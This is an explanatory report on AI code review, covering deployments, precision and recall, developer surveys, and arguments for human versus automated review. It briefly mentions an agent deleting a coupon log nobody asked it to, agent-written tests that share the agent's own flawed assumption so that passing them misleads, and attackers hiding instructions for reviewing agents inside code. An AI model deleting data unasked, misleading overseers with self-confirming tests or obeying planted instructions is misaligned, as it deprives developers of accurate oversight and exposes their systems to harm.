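Suppose a team produces 200 changes, of which 40 contain a serious fault. The AI reviewer flags 60 changes, and 30 of those are faulty. Its precision is 30 out of 60, or 50 percent, and its recall is 30 out of 40, or 75 percent. A person who reads only the flagged changes reads 60 instead of 200 but misses 10 faulty ones. About 7 percent of the unflagged changes (10 out of 140) contain a serious fault, compared with 20 percent of all changes.

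The team can also make the filter looser or stricter. With invented but plausible numbers, the results might be:

| Filter | Changes flagged | Truly faulty | Precision | Recall | Faulty changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 110 | 38 | 35% | 95% | 2 |
| Original | 60 | 30 | 50% | 75% | 10 |
| Strict | 30 | 24 | 80% | 60% | 16 |

A stricter filter usually raises precision because it removes the doubtful findings first, but it can't raise recall because it only removes findings. Improving both at once requires a better reviewer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1-Codex with repository access had higher precision and recall than GPT-5.

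Builders often choose the strict end. Trębacz and colleagues explain the choice with a formula for the value of showing a finding to a developer:

*value = (chance it is right × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)*

Suppose a developer needs 10 minutes to check a finding, a correct finding saves an hour of later work, and a false one wastes another 20 minutes. The finding is then worth posting only if it has at least a 38 percent chance of being right. But if the fault would take ten hours to repair later, a 5 percent chance is enough. Different kinds of problem therefore need different thresholds, and a reviewer that applies one strict threshold to everything will hide some warnings worth checking.

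False alarms also make developers trust a reviewer less. Uber's engineers quickly lost confidence in a tool that made poor comments, and OpenAI deliberately accepted lower recall because people bypass a noisy reviewer. Copilot posted no comments in 29 percent of its reviews as of March 2026, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, which says silence is better than noise. Precision is also easier to observe than recall, because developers can complain about a false alarm within minutes but may not notice a fault the reviewer missed.

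All of this assumes that people still read the changes the AI reviewer doesn't flag. If a team merges those changes unread, the 16 faults that get past the strict filter reach customers, and recall matters much more than it does when the reviewer only assists a person.

GitHub's December 2026 figures for its three tiers show how cost rises with the share of issues caught, though GitHub is reporting on a product it sells. Max caught an estimated 67 percent of the issues at a median cost of $7.90 per review, compared with an estimated 61 percent at $1.18 for Balanced and 57 percent at $0.19 for Lite. Balanced had the highest precision, with 75 percent of its comments pointing to real issues. If those rates held for the 40 faults in the example, moving from Balanced to Max would catch two or three more of them and add about $1,340 to the cost of reviewing 200 changes. That is a small expense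 for a payment system but probably not worthwhile for an internal dashboard.

### Comments, fixes and blocked merges

The surviving findings appear as comments on the lines they concern, usually with a severity. Anthropic's product marks each as a bug to fix before merging, a minor issue, or a bug that predates the change. Copilot often includes replacement code that the developer can accept with a click. The developer can also pass a comment to GitHub's coding agent, which makes the correction.

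Automated reviewers differ in how they handle disagreement. Cloudflare's coordinator drops a finding if the developer replies "won't fix". If the developer objects to the finding, the coordinator evaluates the reasons and either drops it or replies with a counterargument. Copilot doesn't process replies to its comments, and GitHub warns in its instructions that a second review may repeat comments the developer has already dismissed.

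An automated reviewer can also affect whether a pull request is merged. Anthropic's Code Review neither approves nor blocks pull requests. Copilot only comments by default, but since September 2026 teams have been able to count its approval toward the number a pull request needs, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). A new commit cancels that approval, as it would a colleague's. This is a considerable change from GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI*, which had described the pull request as a guarantee that nothing ships until a person is willing to own it. GitHub still tells users in its documentation to add a human review.

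Cloudflare gives its reviewer more authority. The coordinator approves a change that has only suggestions or a few warnings, withdraws its approval when several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, and blocks the merge for any critical finding. Engineers can override the coordinator by commenting "break glass", which they did 288 times in the first month, on 0.6 percent of changes. The low number is encouraging but doesn't show that the blocks were right, since engineers may find it easier to satisfy the reviewer than to override it.

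### Review inside the agent's loop

Automated review can also happen before the pull request, while the agent is still working. The agent writes code, receives findings, corrects the code and requests another review. This cycle may repeat several times before a person sees anything.

Developers can run an AI review themselves before sharing their code. Many OpenAI engineers run the `/review` command before pushing their code, and Cloudflare has a command that runs the same agents and prompts on a developer's laptop as on the company's servers. GitHub interviewed developers about Copilot, its own product, and reported that those who had it review their code before opening a pull request cut later back-and-forth by roughly a third.

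Uber has connected the reviewer directly to the agents, so the same rules apply to agents and people. Bond and Ketkar (2026), in *Building uReview, Uber’s Multi-Agent Code Review Engine*, argue that the reviewer must be more accurate when agents act on its comments. An engineer can ignore a wrong comment, but an agent may change the code to satisfy it, request another review and then reverse the change. Bond observes, however, that an agent will work through 100 tiny corrections that would exasperate a person. But agents don't complain about bad rules, and Uber had relied on engineers' complaints to improve the reviewer.

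Access to the original request could give an early reviewer an advantage over a later one. A reviewer that had the customer's complaint about a $50 order, for example, might flag the agent's decision to subtract discounts. But an agent that reviews its own work may accept the same reasoning again.

OpenAI has some evidence on how well a model reviews its own code, because the same underlying model writes and reviews code in Codex. Trębacz and colleagues found that developers changed the code after 46 percent of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, and after 53 percent of its comments on people's pull requests. When the researchers limited how much reasoning the reviewer could do, its recall of known faults also fell faster on Codex's code. They consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code so far. The gap could mean that the reviewer is slightly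 worse at judging its own model's work, or that developers take less care with an agent's code. The recall test used only faults that people had already identified, so it could not detect faults that both people and the reviewer miss.

Early review is also easy to skip. Uber keeps a review on its central platform because it can't control what developers run on their own machines or whether they heed the warnings.

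### The Beko study

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) was the first detailed study of such a tool inside an ordinary company. Beko, a home appliance maker, had given 238 software staff a reviewer based on the open-source program Qodo PR Agent and OpenAI's GPT-4. The study covered 4,335 pull requests from three projects, including 1,568 that the tool had reviewed.

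Beko required developers to label what they had done about each comment. They marked 73.8 percent of 1,408 labeled comments as resolved and 21.3 percent as "won't fix", a label for comments that were wrong or impossible to carry out. The share resolved ranged from 55 percent in one project to 90 percent in another. These figures may overstate how often developers acted on the comments. Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that developers might have chosen "resolved" without changing anything, and they counted only 157 commits after review comments. One commit can address several comments, but 157 is a small number for about 1,040 resolved comments.

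Pull requests stayed open longer after the tool arrived, 8 hours 20 minutes on average instead of 5 hours 52 minutes. The projects differed sharply:

| Project | Average time open before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Online sales portal for businesses | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min |
| Management platform | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min |
| AI product hub | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min |

Developers may have spent the extra time fixing real problems or dealing with useless comments, and the comparison can't show which. It also had no control group to rule out other causes, such as the summer holidays that fell within the study. The tool didn't clearly reduce the work of human reviewers, who left 0.31 comments per pull request before and 0.28 after, while the tool left 3.65. The study is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old and Beko's tool had none of the elaborate checking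 that Cloudflare and GitHub describe.

### What later deployments report

Companies have since published figures for much larger deployments. Uber and Cloudflare built their reviewers for their own use, while the other three companies in this table sell theirs:

| Reviewer and date | Volume | Time and cost per review | Response to comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, late 2025 (Trębacz and colleagues) | Over 100,000 outside pull requests a day | – | 52.7% led to a code change |
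| Anthropic Code Review, March 2026 (Anthropic) | Nearly every pull request at Anthropic | About 20 minutes; $15–25 | Engineers marked under 1% of findings incorrect |
| Copilot, 2026 (GitHub; Help Net Security) | 60 million reviews by March | 4 to 12 minutes; $0.19 to $7.90 | Up to 75% pointed to real issues |
| uReview, 2025–2026 (Roy Choudhary and colleagues; Bond and Ketkar) | About 25,000 comments a week | 4 minutes | Engineers addressed about 67% |
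| Cloudflare, March–April 2026 (Cloudflare) | 131,246 reviews in 30 days | Under 4 minutes; $1.19 | – |

Readers can't use the last column to rank the products, because each company measured something different. Anthropic's figure counts only findings that an engineer marked as wrong. At Uber, only about 10 percent of comments receive any feedback, and if Anthropic's engineers are similar, they would leave most false alarms unmarked. Uber's measure is more careful. The company runs uReview five more times on the finished code and considers a comment addressed if none of the runs repeats it. But a developer can still address a wrong comment just to make it go away.

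Atlassian, which sells software for development teams, evaluated its reviewer over a year. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) reports that 38.7 percent of the reviewer's comments led to a code change. That is about half of Beko's figure, but Beko's older tool may not have been better, because its figure is based on the labels developers chose and Atlassian's is based on what they did to the code.

Recall appears less often in these reports because measuring it requires knowing which faults the reviewer missed. OpenHands, another seller, compares its reviewer with the suggestions that developers adopted, whether from the reviewer or from a person, so a fault that nobody mentioned doesn't count against the reviewer.

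The companies' figures also contain errors. Uber's 2025 account gives 65,000 changes as both a weekly and a monthly total. Cloudflare says its security agent had the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4 percent, but its own counts put the code quality agent's at nearly 9 percent.

Results on speed still conflict, as they did at Beko. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) reports that the average time to merge fell by 58 percent after the company introduced its reviewer, but there was no comparison group. At Uber, engineers waited up to three hours for a first review in 2024 and nine hours in 2026, despite uReview, because pull requests had become larger and more numerous. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, in which those who used AI review had no less difficulty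 keeping up with the volume of pull requests.

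## Why some developers read and annotate the work themselves

Tane's one rule is to "never let Claude write code until you've reviewed and approved a written plan." A second AI model could do some of that reviewing. Developers who still read and annotate the work themselves give several reasons, only some of which require a human reviewer. Any competent reviewer that didn't write the code could satisfy the rest.

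### Knowledge the agent doesn't have

In Tane's experience, Claude understands code very well but doesn't know the product's priorities, what frustrates its users, or which trade-offs Tane will accept. It sometimes proposes a solution that is technically correct but wrong for the project. One plan gave every item in a list its own visibility setting. Tane wrote in a note that visibility should be set for the whole list, so that making a list public would make everything in it public, and told Claude to restructure that part of the plan. Tane also didn't want a download feature yet and removed it in another note.

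Agents also miss things that a colleague would probably infer. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work. One gave the example of a plan to go from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent would build exactly that, without the setting for the length of the stop that the developer also wanted. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so current agents may fill more of these gaps.

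Some of this knowledge is less private than Tane suggests. In one note, Tane tells Claude which command to use for database migrations, and a team could put that in its standing instructions once. A thorough agent or AI reviewer could find the basis for the note about redundant retry logic in the code. But the note about list visibility records a product decision, which searching the code would not reveal.

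The developer may not have the missing knowledge either. One interviewee had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," they said, but they admitted they couldn't judge Go code well. Reading every line added little, and a second model that was good at Go might have reviewed the code better.

### Correcting the approach before there is code

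Several interviewees planned carefully with the agent to avoid repairs later. One had learned from experience not to leave it unsupervised, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of the project, forget it a few hours later and make a different one elsewhere. Another developer wrote the crucial piece of code by hand after a plan repeatedly got the main point wrong.

Two interviewees complained that every correction to finished code means another full review, because the agent may have changed other parts of the code too. Correcting a plan might only mean rereading a page. Intervening while the agent works isn't easy either. One developer found that redirecting an agent didn't get it back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

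In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* (2025), Edward Yang, a contributor to the machine-learning library PyTorch, is more relaxed about late corrections. If a model's fix is hard to understand, Yang tells it to try another way until the diff is obviously correct. Yang doesn't mind discarding code, because the effort went into understanding the problem rather than typing. This suits a change small enough to read several times, but Tane's order seems less wasteful for a migration that touches fifty files.

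Planning carefully can also make developers overconfident. Five of the interviewees relied on the plan when they reviewed the result, as if the agent had followed it faithfully. One looked at the plan and the final outcome and didn't care what happened in between. The risk is that the code departs from the approved plan, as it did for Tane.

An AI reviewer could find many technical faults in a plan, such as a step that calls a function that doesn't exist. It is less useful for choosing between two workable approaches when the choice depends on what the team wants to maintain for the next five years.

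### An agent's check of its own work

Suppose the agent that subtracted discounts in the shop's delivery rule also wrote a test for it. The test creates a $55 order with a $10 coupon and checks that a delivery charge is added. It passes because the test and the code contain the same assumption. The agent can then truthfully report that all tests pass, even though the shop has a policy that nobody chose.

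This is a good objection to having an agent review its own work, but it doesn't show that the reviewer has to be a person. A separate AI reviewer could also question the discount, unless it has the same blind spots as the first model.

The developer who ran the agent isn't fully independent either. Someone who approved the words "after discounts" in the plan probably won't object to them in the code. A colleague seeing the change for the first time may be more likely to question them, despite knowing less about the request.

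### What reviewers want from AI pull requests

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about how they review. They asked each person matched questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests generated mainly by AI. Seventy-eight percent of respondents had reviewed at least 10 mainly AI-generated pull requests, and almost half had reviewed more than 40.

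Asked how far they trusted the code before examining it, 64.9 percent rated AI pull requests lower than human ones. Another 24.3 percent rated them the same, and 10.9 percent rated them higher. The gap was about as large among experienced reviewers as among newer ones. Other answers differed as well:

| Answer | Human pull requests | AI pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
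| Would approve mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would approve mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If doubt remains: approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| If doubt remains: ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| If doubt remains: block until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |

More respondents said they would run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic in an AI change (65.0 percent) than in a human one (52.1 percent). But they were less willing to approve an AI change because of the tests alone. About one in five would rewrite part of the logic themselves to check it, almost twice the share for human changes.

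In response to an open question, 158 people described what makes AI pull requests harder to approve. The most common difficulty, mentioned by 40.5 percent, was that the AI lacked the project's context. Almost 30 percent mentioned code that looks right but isn't, and similar shares mentioned unclear intent and the lack of an accountable author. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

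These answers are self-reported, and reviewers who say they reason through every critical case may still skim the diff at the end of a long day. The question about human changes always came first, with the AI version on the same page, which may have encouraged respondents to exaggerate the contrast. They may also have pictured larger or worse changes when they thought of AI, and so reacted to more than authorship. The survey can't show whether stricter reviewers catch more faults.

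In an experiment that Rahman and colleagues cite, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject code revisions labeled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions. Reviewers may therefore be less suspicious of AI code in practice than they say they are. Developers also accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex, so their reviews may be least reliable for the hardest code.

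Public records show people reviewing more of this work. On GitHub, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. Agarwal and colleagues found that this share had fallen to about 14 percent by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. The records show whether somebody reviewed a change, but not how carefully.

### Answering for the result

The survey by Rahman and colleagues on reviewing pull requests shows that reviewers want someone to have studied an agent's work before they review it, though it doesn't directly explain why developers annotate their own agents' work. When deciding how far to trust an AI pull request, 57.5 percent of respondents considered the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, and 32.3 percent considered the tool's reputation. For AI changes, 33.9 percent listed a statement that the submitter can explain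 and maintain the change among the information they most wanted to receive with it, compared with 16.3 percent for human changes. A developer who hasn't read the code would find it hard to make that statement honestly.

One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." This developer works on part of a larger system and attends meetings where other people make decisions that depend on knowing exactly how the code works. In those meetings, the developer has to be able to explain the code, and it would not be enough to say that the agent wrote it.

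Most developers want a person to decide whether a change is ready to ship, but many would let a coding agent help check it first. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) surveyed 242 people, mostly in Germany, for *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*. Of the 171 who regularly used coding agents, 86 percent wanted a person to make that decision, alone or mainly. For finding gaps, risks and problems in the change, 36 percent wanted a person to do the work alone or mainly, another 36 percent would leave it mainly or entirely to the agent, and 28 percent would split it about equally.

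Responsibility doesn't always require reading everything, since engineering managers routinely answer for code they have never seen. Ververs and colleagues also studied what four respected programmers had written in 2025 about working with agents. All four considered themselves fully responsible for the result, but one, Peter Steinberger, looked after the architecture and checked the code selectively. Accountability seems to require a person who can decide how much checking a change needs and accept the consequences if the checking was too little.

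Reading the code doesn't cover everything a developer might have to answer for, because an agent's actions can do damage that never appears in the diff. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 105 of 202 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code. Of those 105, 61 percent often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance.

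Developers who are responsible for code can still find it boring to review. One respondent told Ververs and colleagues that judging an agent's code "quickly gets boring, repetitive", until "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works". A developer who signs off this way is still accountable for the code but has stopped checking it.

### Understanding the system, and agreeing about it

Developers also read an agent's code to understand it. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a system for supervising coding agents, includes a survey of 21 experienced users. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code. An interviewee in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study already had trouble understanding the code. Even a change as small as a font size took quite a while because they first had to work out how the agent had organized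 it.

Developers who need to understand the code have to do so themselves, but they have other ways to do it than reading line by line. When Ververs and colleagues asked developers how they would like to work with an agent, the most common form of collaboration was question and answer. One respondent lets the agent build a prototype, then asks questions until they understand how it works. An interviewee in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study asks the agent to diagram how data moves through large pull requests. Both methods depend on the agent describing its code accurately, so a careful developer would still check some of the explanation against the code.

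Yang adds a reason that concerns the team. Language models often write overly defensive code, such as code that catches errors that can't occur or checks a value's type when the rest of the system already guarantees it. When a colleague submits such code, Yang comments on it mainly because the colleague didn't see anything wrong with it. If the only goal were to fix the code, Yang could simply give the comments to Claude Code. The colleague may not have read the code, in which case they should, or they may not know about the guarantee, in which case the two of them need to talk.

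Yang therefore thinks code review within a team should mainly help people agree about the system. The author should get the model's output to match their own judgment before asking for a colleague's more valuable attention. Ideally, Yang would never have to comment on a mechanical problem, because the author would already have fixed it. This is a strong argument for author-side review, but it also leaves a large role for AI reviewers, which could remove the mechanical problems before either person looks.

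Yang also argues that people have to maintain the shared idea of the system because models have no memory and must rediscover it every time they run. A commenter on the post objected that instruction and memory files now fill some of this gap. These files do help the model, and a team could use them to record its rule about defensive code. But putting the rule in a file for agents won't persuade a colleague who disagrees with it or doesn't understand it.

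Some reasons are personal and have little to do with software quality. Fourteen of the 154 people who described their ideal way of working to Ververs and colleagues mentioned purely personal preferences. One saw software as a craft and wondered what value they had if they only defined tasks. Another had coded for almost 30 years and never wanted to write another line. These preferences aren't mistakes, and evidence about bugs is unlikely to change them.

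### Comments on exact lines

Plannotator's maker said on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, that they wanted a better way to review Claude's plans, annotate particular sections and share them with teammates. The product's current promise is that the agent will revise its plan "based on exactly what you said". Crit's persistent comments are based on a similar idea.

When a plan contains three retry steps and only one is wrong, a comment on that step shows exactly which one the developer means. In a chat message, the developer would have to describe it. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of annotations with equally detailed chat messages, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Annotation may also help because developers have to read the plan closely to comment on it.

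Line comments don't work well for problems that aren't tied to one line, such as a missing test or a bad overall structure. Tane sometimes does better with a comparison, such as telling Claude that a new table should look exactly like the existing users table. That covers the header, spacing and pagination, which would otherwise take several line comments.

An agent can act on an automated reviewer's exact comments as easily as on a person's. This is a reason to prefer precise feedback, whoever writes it.

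### What a better specification could replace

One response to many of these reasons is to write a better specification, a description of what the software must do. If the request had said that coupons last 90 days, no one would have needed to correct "30 days" in the plan. One developer interviewed in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study took this idea much further, arguing that if people reviewed every test and made sure the tests fully captured what the product manager or designer wanted, they could treat the code as a black box and let the AI regenerate it whenever the requirements changed.

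That would shift the human work to deciding whether the tests capture what the product manager wants. This may well be a better use of a person's time, since a test can state a business rule in a few lines. But tests are better at recording what should happen than at ruling out everything that shouldn't, such as the deletion of the coupon log.

Developers who prefer to read the work also reply that they form some judgments only when they see a concrete proposal. The shop's developer had no reason to mention that support staff look up old coupons until the agent proposed deleting those coupons every night. Nobody could write a specification that ruled out every unwanted idea. Interviewees described a similar difficulty with instructions. One said that developers don't always know in advance how much guidance an agent will need, and another compared writing a coherent prompt to writing a story.

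This is probably the best argument for annotating plans, and it explains why Tane may go through several rounds with one document. It is a weaker argument for reading code, because a person can also react to a prototype, a screenshot or a running program. Tane judges visual work in the browser and makes corrections such as "there's a 2px gap" there. For a pricing rule, a reviewer might find the right objection faster from a table of sample orders and their delivery fees than from the diff.

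The agent could also ask the developer about important decisions. One of Ververs and colleagues' respondents wanted it to work without supervision and stop at checkpoints to present its evidence, its assumptions and a few important decisions. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 users preferred to check in at major milestones. This would save a lot of reading, but only if the agent recognizes which decisions are important. If it treated the nightly deletion as routine housekeeping, it would not ask about it, and the developer would find it only by reading the plan.

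### Asking the people who annotate

No published study appears to have asked users of Plannotator, Crit or similar tools why they annotate. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues come closest because they cover both planning and line-by-line reading. But 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and most participants gave their agents fairly small tasks. Ververs and colleagues asked a broader group how they wanted to work with agents, but not why they would use an annotation tool.

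Saved plans don't show why some developers read and annotate the work themselves, either. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 software projects on GitHub and found 85 plan files in ten of them, with 66 in a single project. Only seven plans were revised after they were first saved, but developers may have read and annotated the others before saving them. The files don't show whether an agent or a person wrote a given sentence, or why.

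Because Plannotator saves annotations, researchers could ask developers to review their last 20 and say, for each one, whether they could have included it in the original request and whether another reviewer could have made the same comment. If both answers are no, the annotation would have needed that particular developer to read the work.

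## The case for leaving all or part of review to machines

Some comments developers make on an agent's work could come from any competent reviewer, and an AI reviewer is much cheaper than a colleague. Monperrus would therefore leave nearly all routine review to agents. In his March 2026 essay *How to Kill the Code Review*, Ankit Jain proposes that people review what the software is supposed to do and leave the code to layers of automatic checks. Others, including the software engineer Addy Osmani, would let AI read everything first and reserve human review for risky changes.

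### Agents as the main reviewers

Monperrus makes three claims. The first is that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost. An agent can trace how data moves through a program and check a change against the whole test suite, for every commit and at any hour. It can enforce conventions too subtle for older style checkers and search for known kinds of vulnerability more systematically than a developer taking a quick look. It can also write explanations when a change merges, which Monperrus considers a more reliable way to spread knowledge than comments from a busy colleague.

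This claim is weakest on teamwork. Monperrus lists awareness of teammates' work among the goals of review but does not separately argue that agents can provide it. Monperrus also concedes that teams could lose the informal conversations that pass on unwritten knowledge, and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring. Both also take people's time, so the saving would be smaller than it first appears.

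The second claim is that when agents write the code, mandatory human review gives only the appearance of assurance. An agent can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain subtle mistakes. The reviewer sees that the tests pass, finds a proper check too tiring, and approves. As agents write faster, the review queue also grows, which makes careful reading even less likely. Monperrus concludes that an independent agent should review the code, and a person should step in only when the agents report uncertainty or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

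Many developers would recognize this description, but the source cited for it, the 2015 Microsoft paper on code review, is much older than coding agents. The argument is also about compulsory approval, so it applies less to developers like Tane, who choose to annotate their own agent's work and have a reason to read it closely.

The third claim is that mandatory human review of routine changes is no longer worth the time it takes. Monperrus, citing the study of Google, says developers at large organizations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review, but that study's average of 3.2 hours a week is 8 percent of a 40-hour week. A human reviewer also adds less as agents find more of the faults.

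The paper gives no figures for the benefit, but the earlier example of 200 changes shows how human review could stop being worthwhile. The AI reviewer left 140 of them unflagged, including 10 with a serious fault. Suppose a person takes 20 minutes to read each unflagged change, finds half of the remaining faults, and saves ten hours of repair with each fault found. Reading all 140 takes about 47 hours and saves 50, so it is barely worthwhile. If a better AI reviewer left only four faults, the person would find two, and the same 47 hours of reading would save 20. Monperrus is right that human review becomes less worthwhile as AI review improves, but whether a team still needs it depends on how many faults remain and how much harm each could do, which in a payment system could be far greater than ten hours of repair.

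### The exceptions and the replies

Monperrus makes exceptions for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, but would still let agents approve most commits. These include small features, bug fixes, dependency updates and refactors, which reorganize code without changing what it does.

The paper's conclusion adds another exception, for changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. This exception could be very large. It would cover the shop's delivery fix, which looked like an ordinary bug fix until the agent had to decide whether discounts count. The agents would also have to notice that a requirement was missing before they could ask a person about it.

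Crosley makes this point in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, drawing on experience with a similar system of AI reviewers. Crosley agrees that agents inspect code better than a tired person skimming a large diff, but objects that Monperrus treats human judgment as a rare interruption. Somebody has to decide what "correct" means before agents can check any important change. When an AI reviewer found overstatements in two of Crosley's blog posts, Crosley still had to work out what an accurate version would say.

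Monperrus also answers five objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| A model may miss a fault and approve without comment, where an unsure person would usually speak up | Require several independent agents to agree, and train them to admit uncertainty |
| Models from one family may write a vulnerability and then overlook it | Use specialized security models for approval |
| An attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code | Treat this as a serious threat; no complete defense exists |
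| Agents may not understand the system's long-term design | Review designs separately, because people rarely catch such problems in a diff |
| Agents can't weigh ethical questions or take legal responsibility | Consider ethics when setting requirements and after release; send uncertain or high-risk changes to a person |

The reply about design has some support, since only six of the 570 review comments that Bacchelli and Bird sorted reported a high-level defect. Requiring agents to agree is useful only if they miss different faults. Two agents that each miss 20 percent of faults will both miss only 4 percent if their misses are independent, but the full 20 percent if they miss the same ones. Hidden instructions remain an unsolved problem for AI reviewers, though not for human ones.

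A longer version of Monperrus's paper points out that automated tests already block releases without a named person answering for each result. But an agent that approves a change lets it through, whereas a failed test only stops one. The longer version also says that accountability for harm caused by an approved change still needs sustained attention.

Monperrus reports no new experiment. The evidence that AI comments match those of trained reviewers comes from papers published in 2022 and 2023, before current coding agents existed. Today's AI reviewers are much better than those systems, so those papers may understate the case for AI review, but they can't show that today's agents review better than people. According to the longer version, without a controlled comparison, claims either way "rest on proxy evidence".

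### Reviewing the intent instead of the code

Jain also thinks people can't keep reading all the code, but considers AI review only a stopgap, partly because the AI reviewing the code shares blind spots with the AI that wrote it. Jain would move human review earlier, to specifications, plans and acceptance criteria (the conditions the finished software must meet). Annotating a plan is one way to do that earlier review.

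Laughing Meme's *socialize the plan* (2026) gives a practical reason to involve colleagues at the planning stage. When people wrote code by hand, an objection to the design of a finished change meant wasted work. An agent can quickly produce a new diff from a corrected plan, so colleagues can object more freely.

Once people have agreed on the intent, Jain relies on five layers of checks, each of which can miss things that another may catch. In the first layer, several agents attempt the same task and software picks one version, perhaps the one that passes the most checks, has the smallest diff or adds no new packages. In the shop, the agents might produce both versions of the delivery fix. Each changes one line and adds no packages, so only a check involving a coupon would distinguish them.

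The second layer is deterministic checks, which should give the same answer every time they run on the same code. They include tests, type checks and rules such as a ban on passwords in the code. Jain gives the example of a payment system with a rule that every amount must use a special `Money` type. The team should define the checks before the agent writes the code, so that the checks don't repeat the agent's mistakes.

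In the third layer, people write the acceptance criteria. Jain recommends behavior-driven development, a method in which a team describes behavior in structured English and software runs the descriptions as tests. One for the shop might be:

```gherkin
Given an order of $55 with a $10 coupon
When the customer checks out
Then delivery is free
```

The agent's unwanted subtraction would fail this test. If every criterion passes, nobody needs to read the code.

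The fourth layer limits what an agent can access. An agent repairing a date function would get only the function's file and its tests. Any change to login code or the database structure, or any new dependency, would automatically go to a person. This layer is therefore an exception to Jain's rule that people must not review code.

In the fifth layer, a separate agent verifies the work. It can't edit the code, and the coding agent doesn't know what the verifying agent will check. Another agent may try to break the result with unusual inputs. The verifying agent checks against criteria set by people, which should make it more reliable than an agent looking for whatever seems wrong. Jain's complaint about shared blind spots therefore seems to apply less to it.

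Several of the layers depend on somebody having thought of the requirement, which is the main weakness of any specification. The deletion of the coupon log could pass all five layers.

Readers of the essay raised a related objection, that a full specification is harder to write than the code and that English is ambiguous. Jain replies in *I said code review was dead. Here's what I got wrong*, a follow-up on the blog of Aviator, which Jain runs. The post says that a specification needn't be more than an ordinary ticket or requirements document, and that AI can help write it.

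The follow-up also describes a trial in which a team spent two days writing and reviewing a specification, and an agent then built the feature in about 6,000 lines of code. A second agent checked the code against 65 acceptance criteria in six minutes and judged that 60 passed, 4 failed and 1 passed in part. Aviator says the specification review caught problems that would have forced a complete rework later. The trial shows that the method can produce a large feature and find gaps in it, but the follow-up doesn't report whether a person confirmed the 60 passes or looked for faults outside the criteria.

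### Jain's corrections

In a talk also called *How to Kill the Code Review*, Jain (2026) said that the five layers left out alignment, the way review helps a team share knowledge, train newcomers and settle design questions. Jain also criticized finishing a specification before coding starts, comparing this to the waterfall method, in which a team completes each stage before beginning the next. Developers discover new questions while the agent works, and often never add the answers to the specification.

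Jain now wants to save those answers from the coding session and turn them into acceptance criteria. A reviewer would compare the stated intent with evidence that the feature works, such as screenshots of an agent filling out a new payment form and the resulting database records. Teams would also turn recurring review comments into automatic checks. Jain still expects some manual review, and one slide reads, "Don't kill review on day one."

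Aviator's *How long before we stop reading the code?*, also by Jain, proposes that a reviewer read an eight-line statement of intent before the agent writes a 400-line diff. The article says explicitly that it isn't telling teams to skip reading AI-written code. Jain suggests that a team sorting its past review comments might find that fixed rules could replace 45 percent and tests another 30 percent, leaving 25 percent that need judgment. Jain gives no data for that split, so each team would have to do its own count.

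These corrections bring Jain's position much closer to that of people who still review code. They also describe Verify, a product Aviator was piloting that checks code against stated intent, so Jain has a commercial interest in the argument.

### An AI first pass, with people on the risky changes

In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) accepts that people can no longer read every line, but doesn't want agents to write, review and approve code entirely among themselves, because they can agree confidently on something wrong. Osmani would base the amount of human review on how much damage a change could do, how long the code will last, and how many people need to understand it. A lone developer with no users can leave almost everything to tests and AI, but a team that runs a payment system can't.

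Osmani asks Claude Code or Codex to sort a batch of pull requests into those that look safe, those that need work and those that are dangerous. Osmani then spends a few minutes confirming the ones that look safe, reads the dangerous ones carefully, and makes every merge decision personally.

Danjou (2026), in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, goes further and would let the safest changes merge automatically, such as a dependency update that passes its tests and security scan and has nothing worrying in its release notes. A refactor that passes its tests would get a spot check. Changes to behavior, to interfaces that other code depends on, or to anything hard to undo would get a deep review. Danjou, whose company Mergify sells merge automation, adds that no AI reviewer will point out that a correct refactor is a waste of time because the company plans to drop the feature next quarter.

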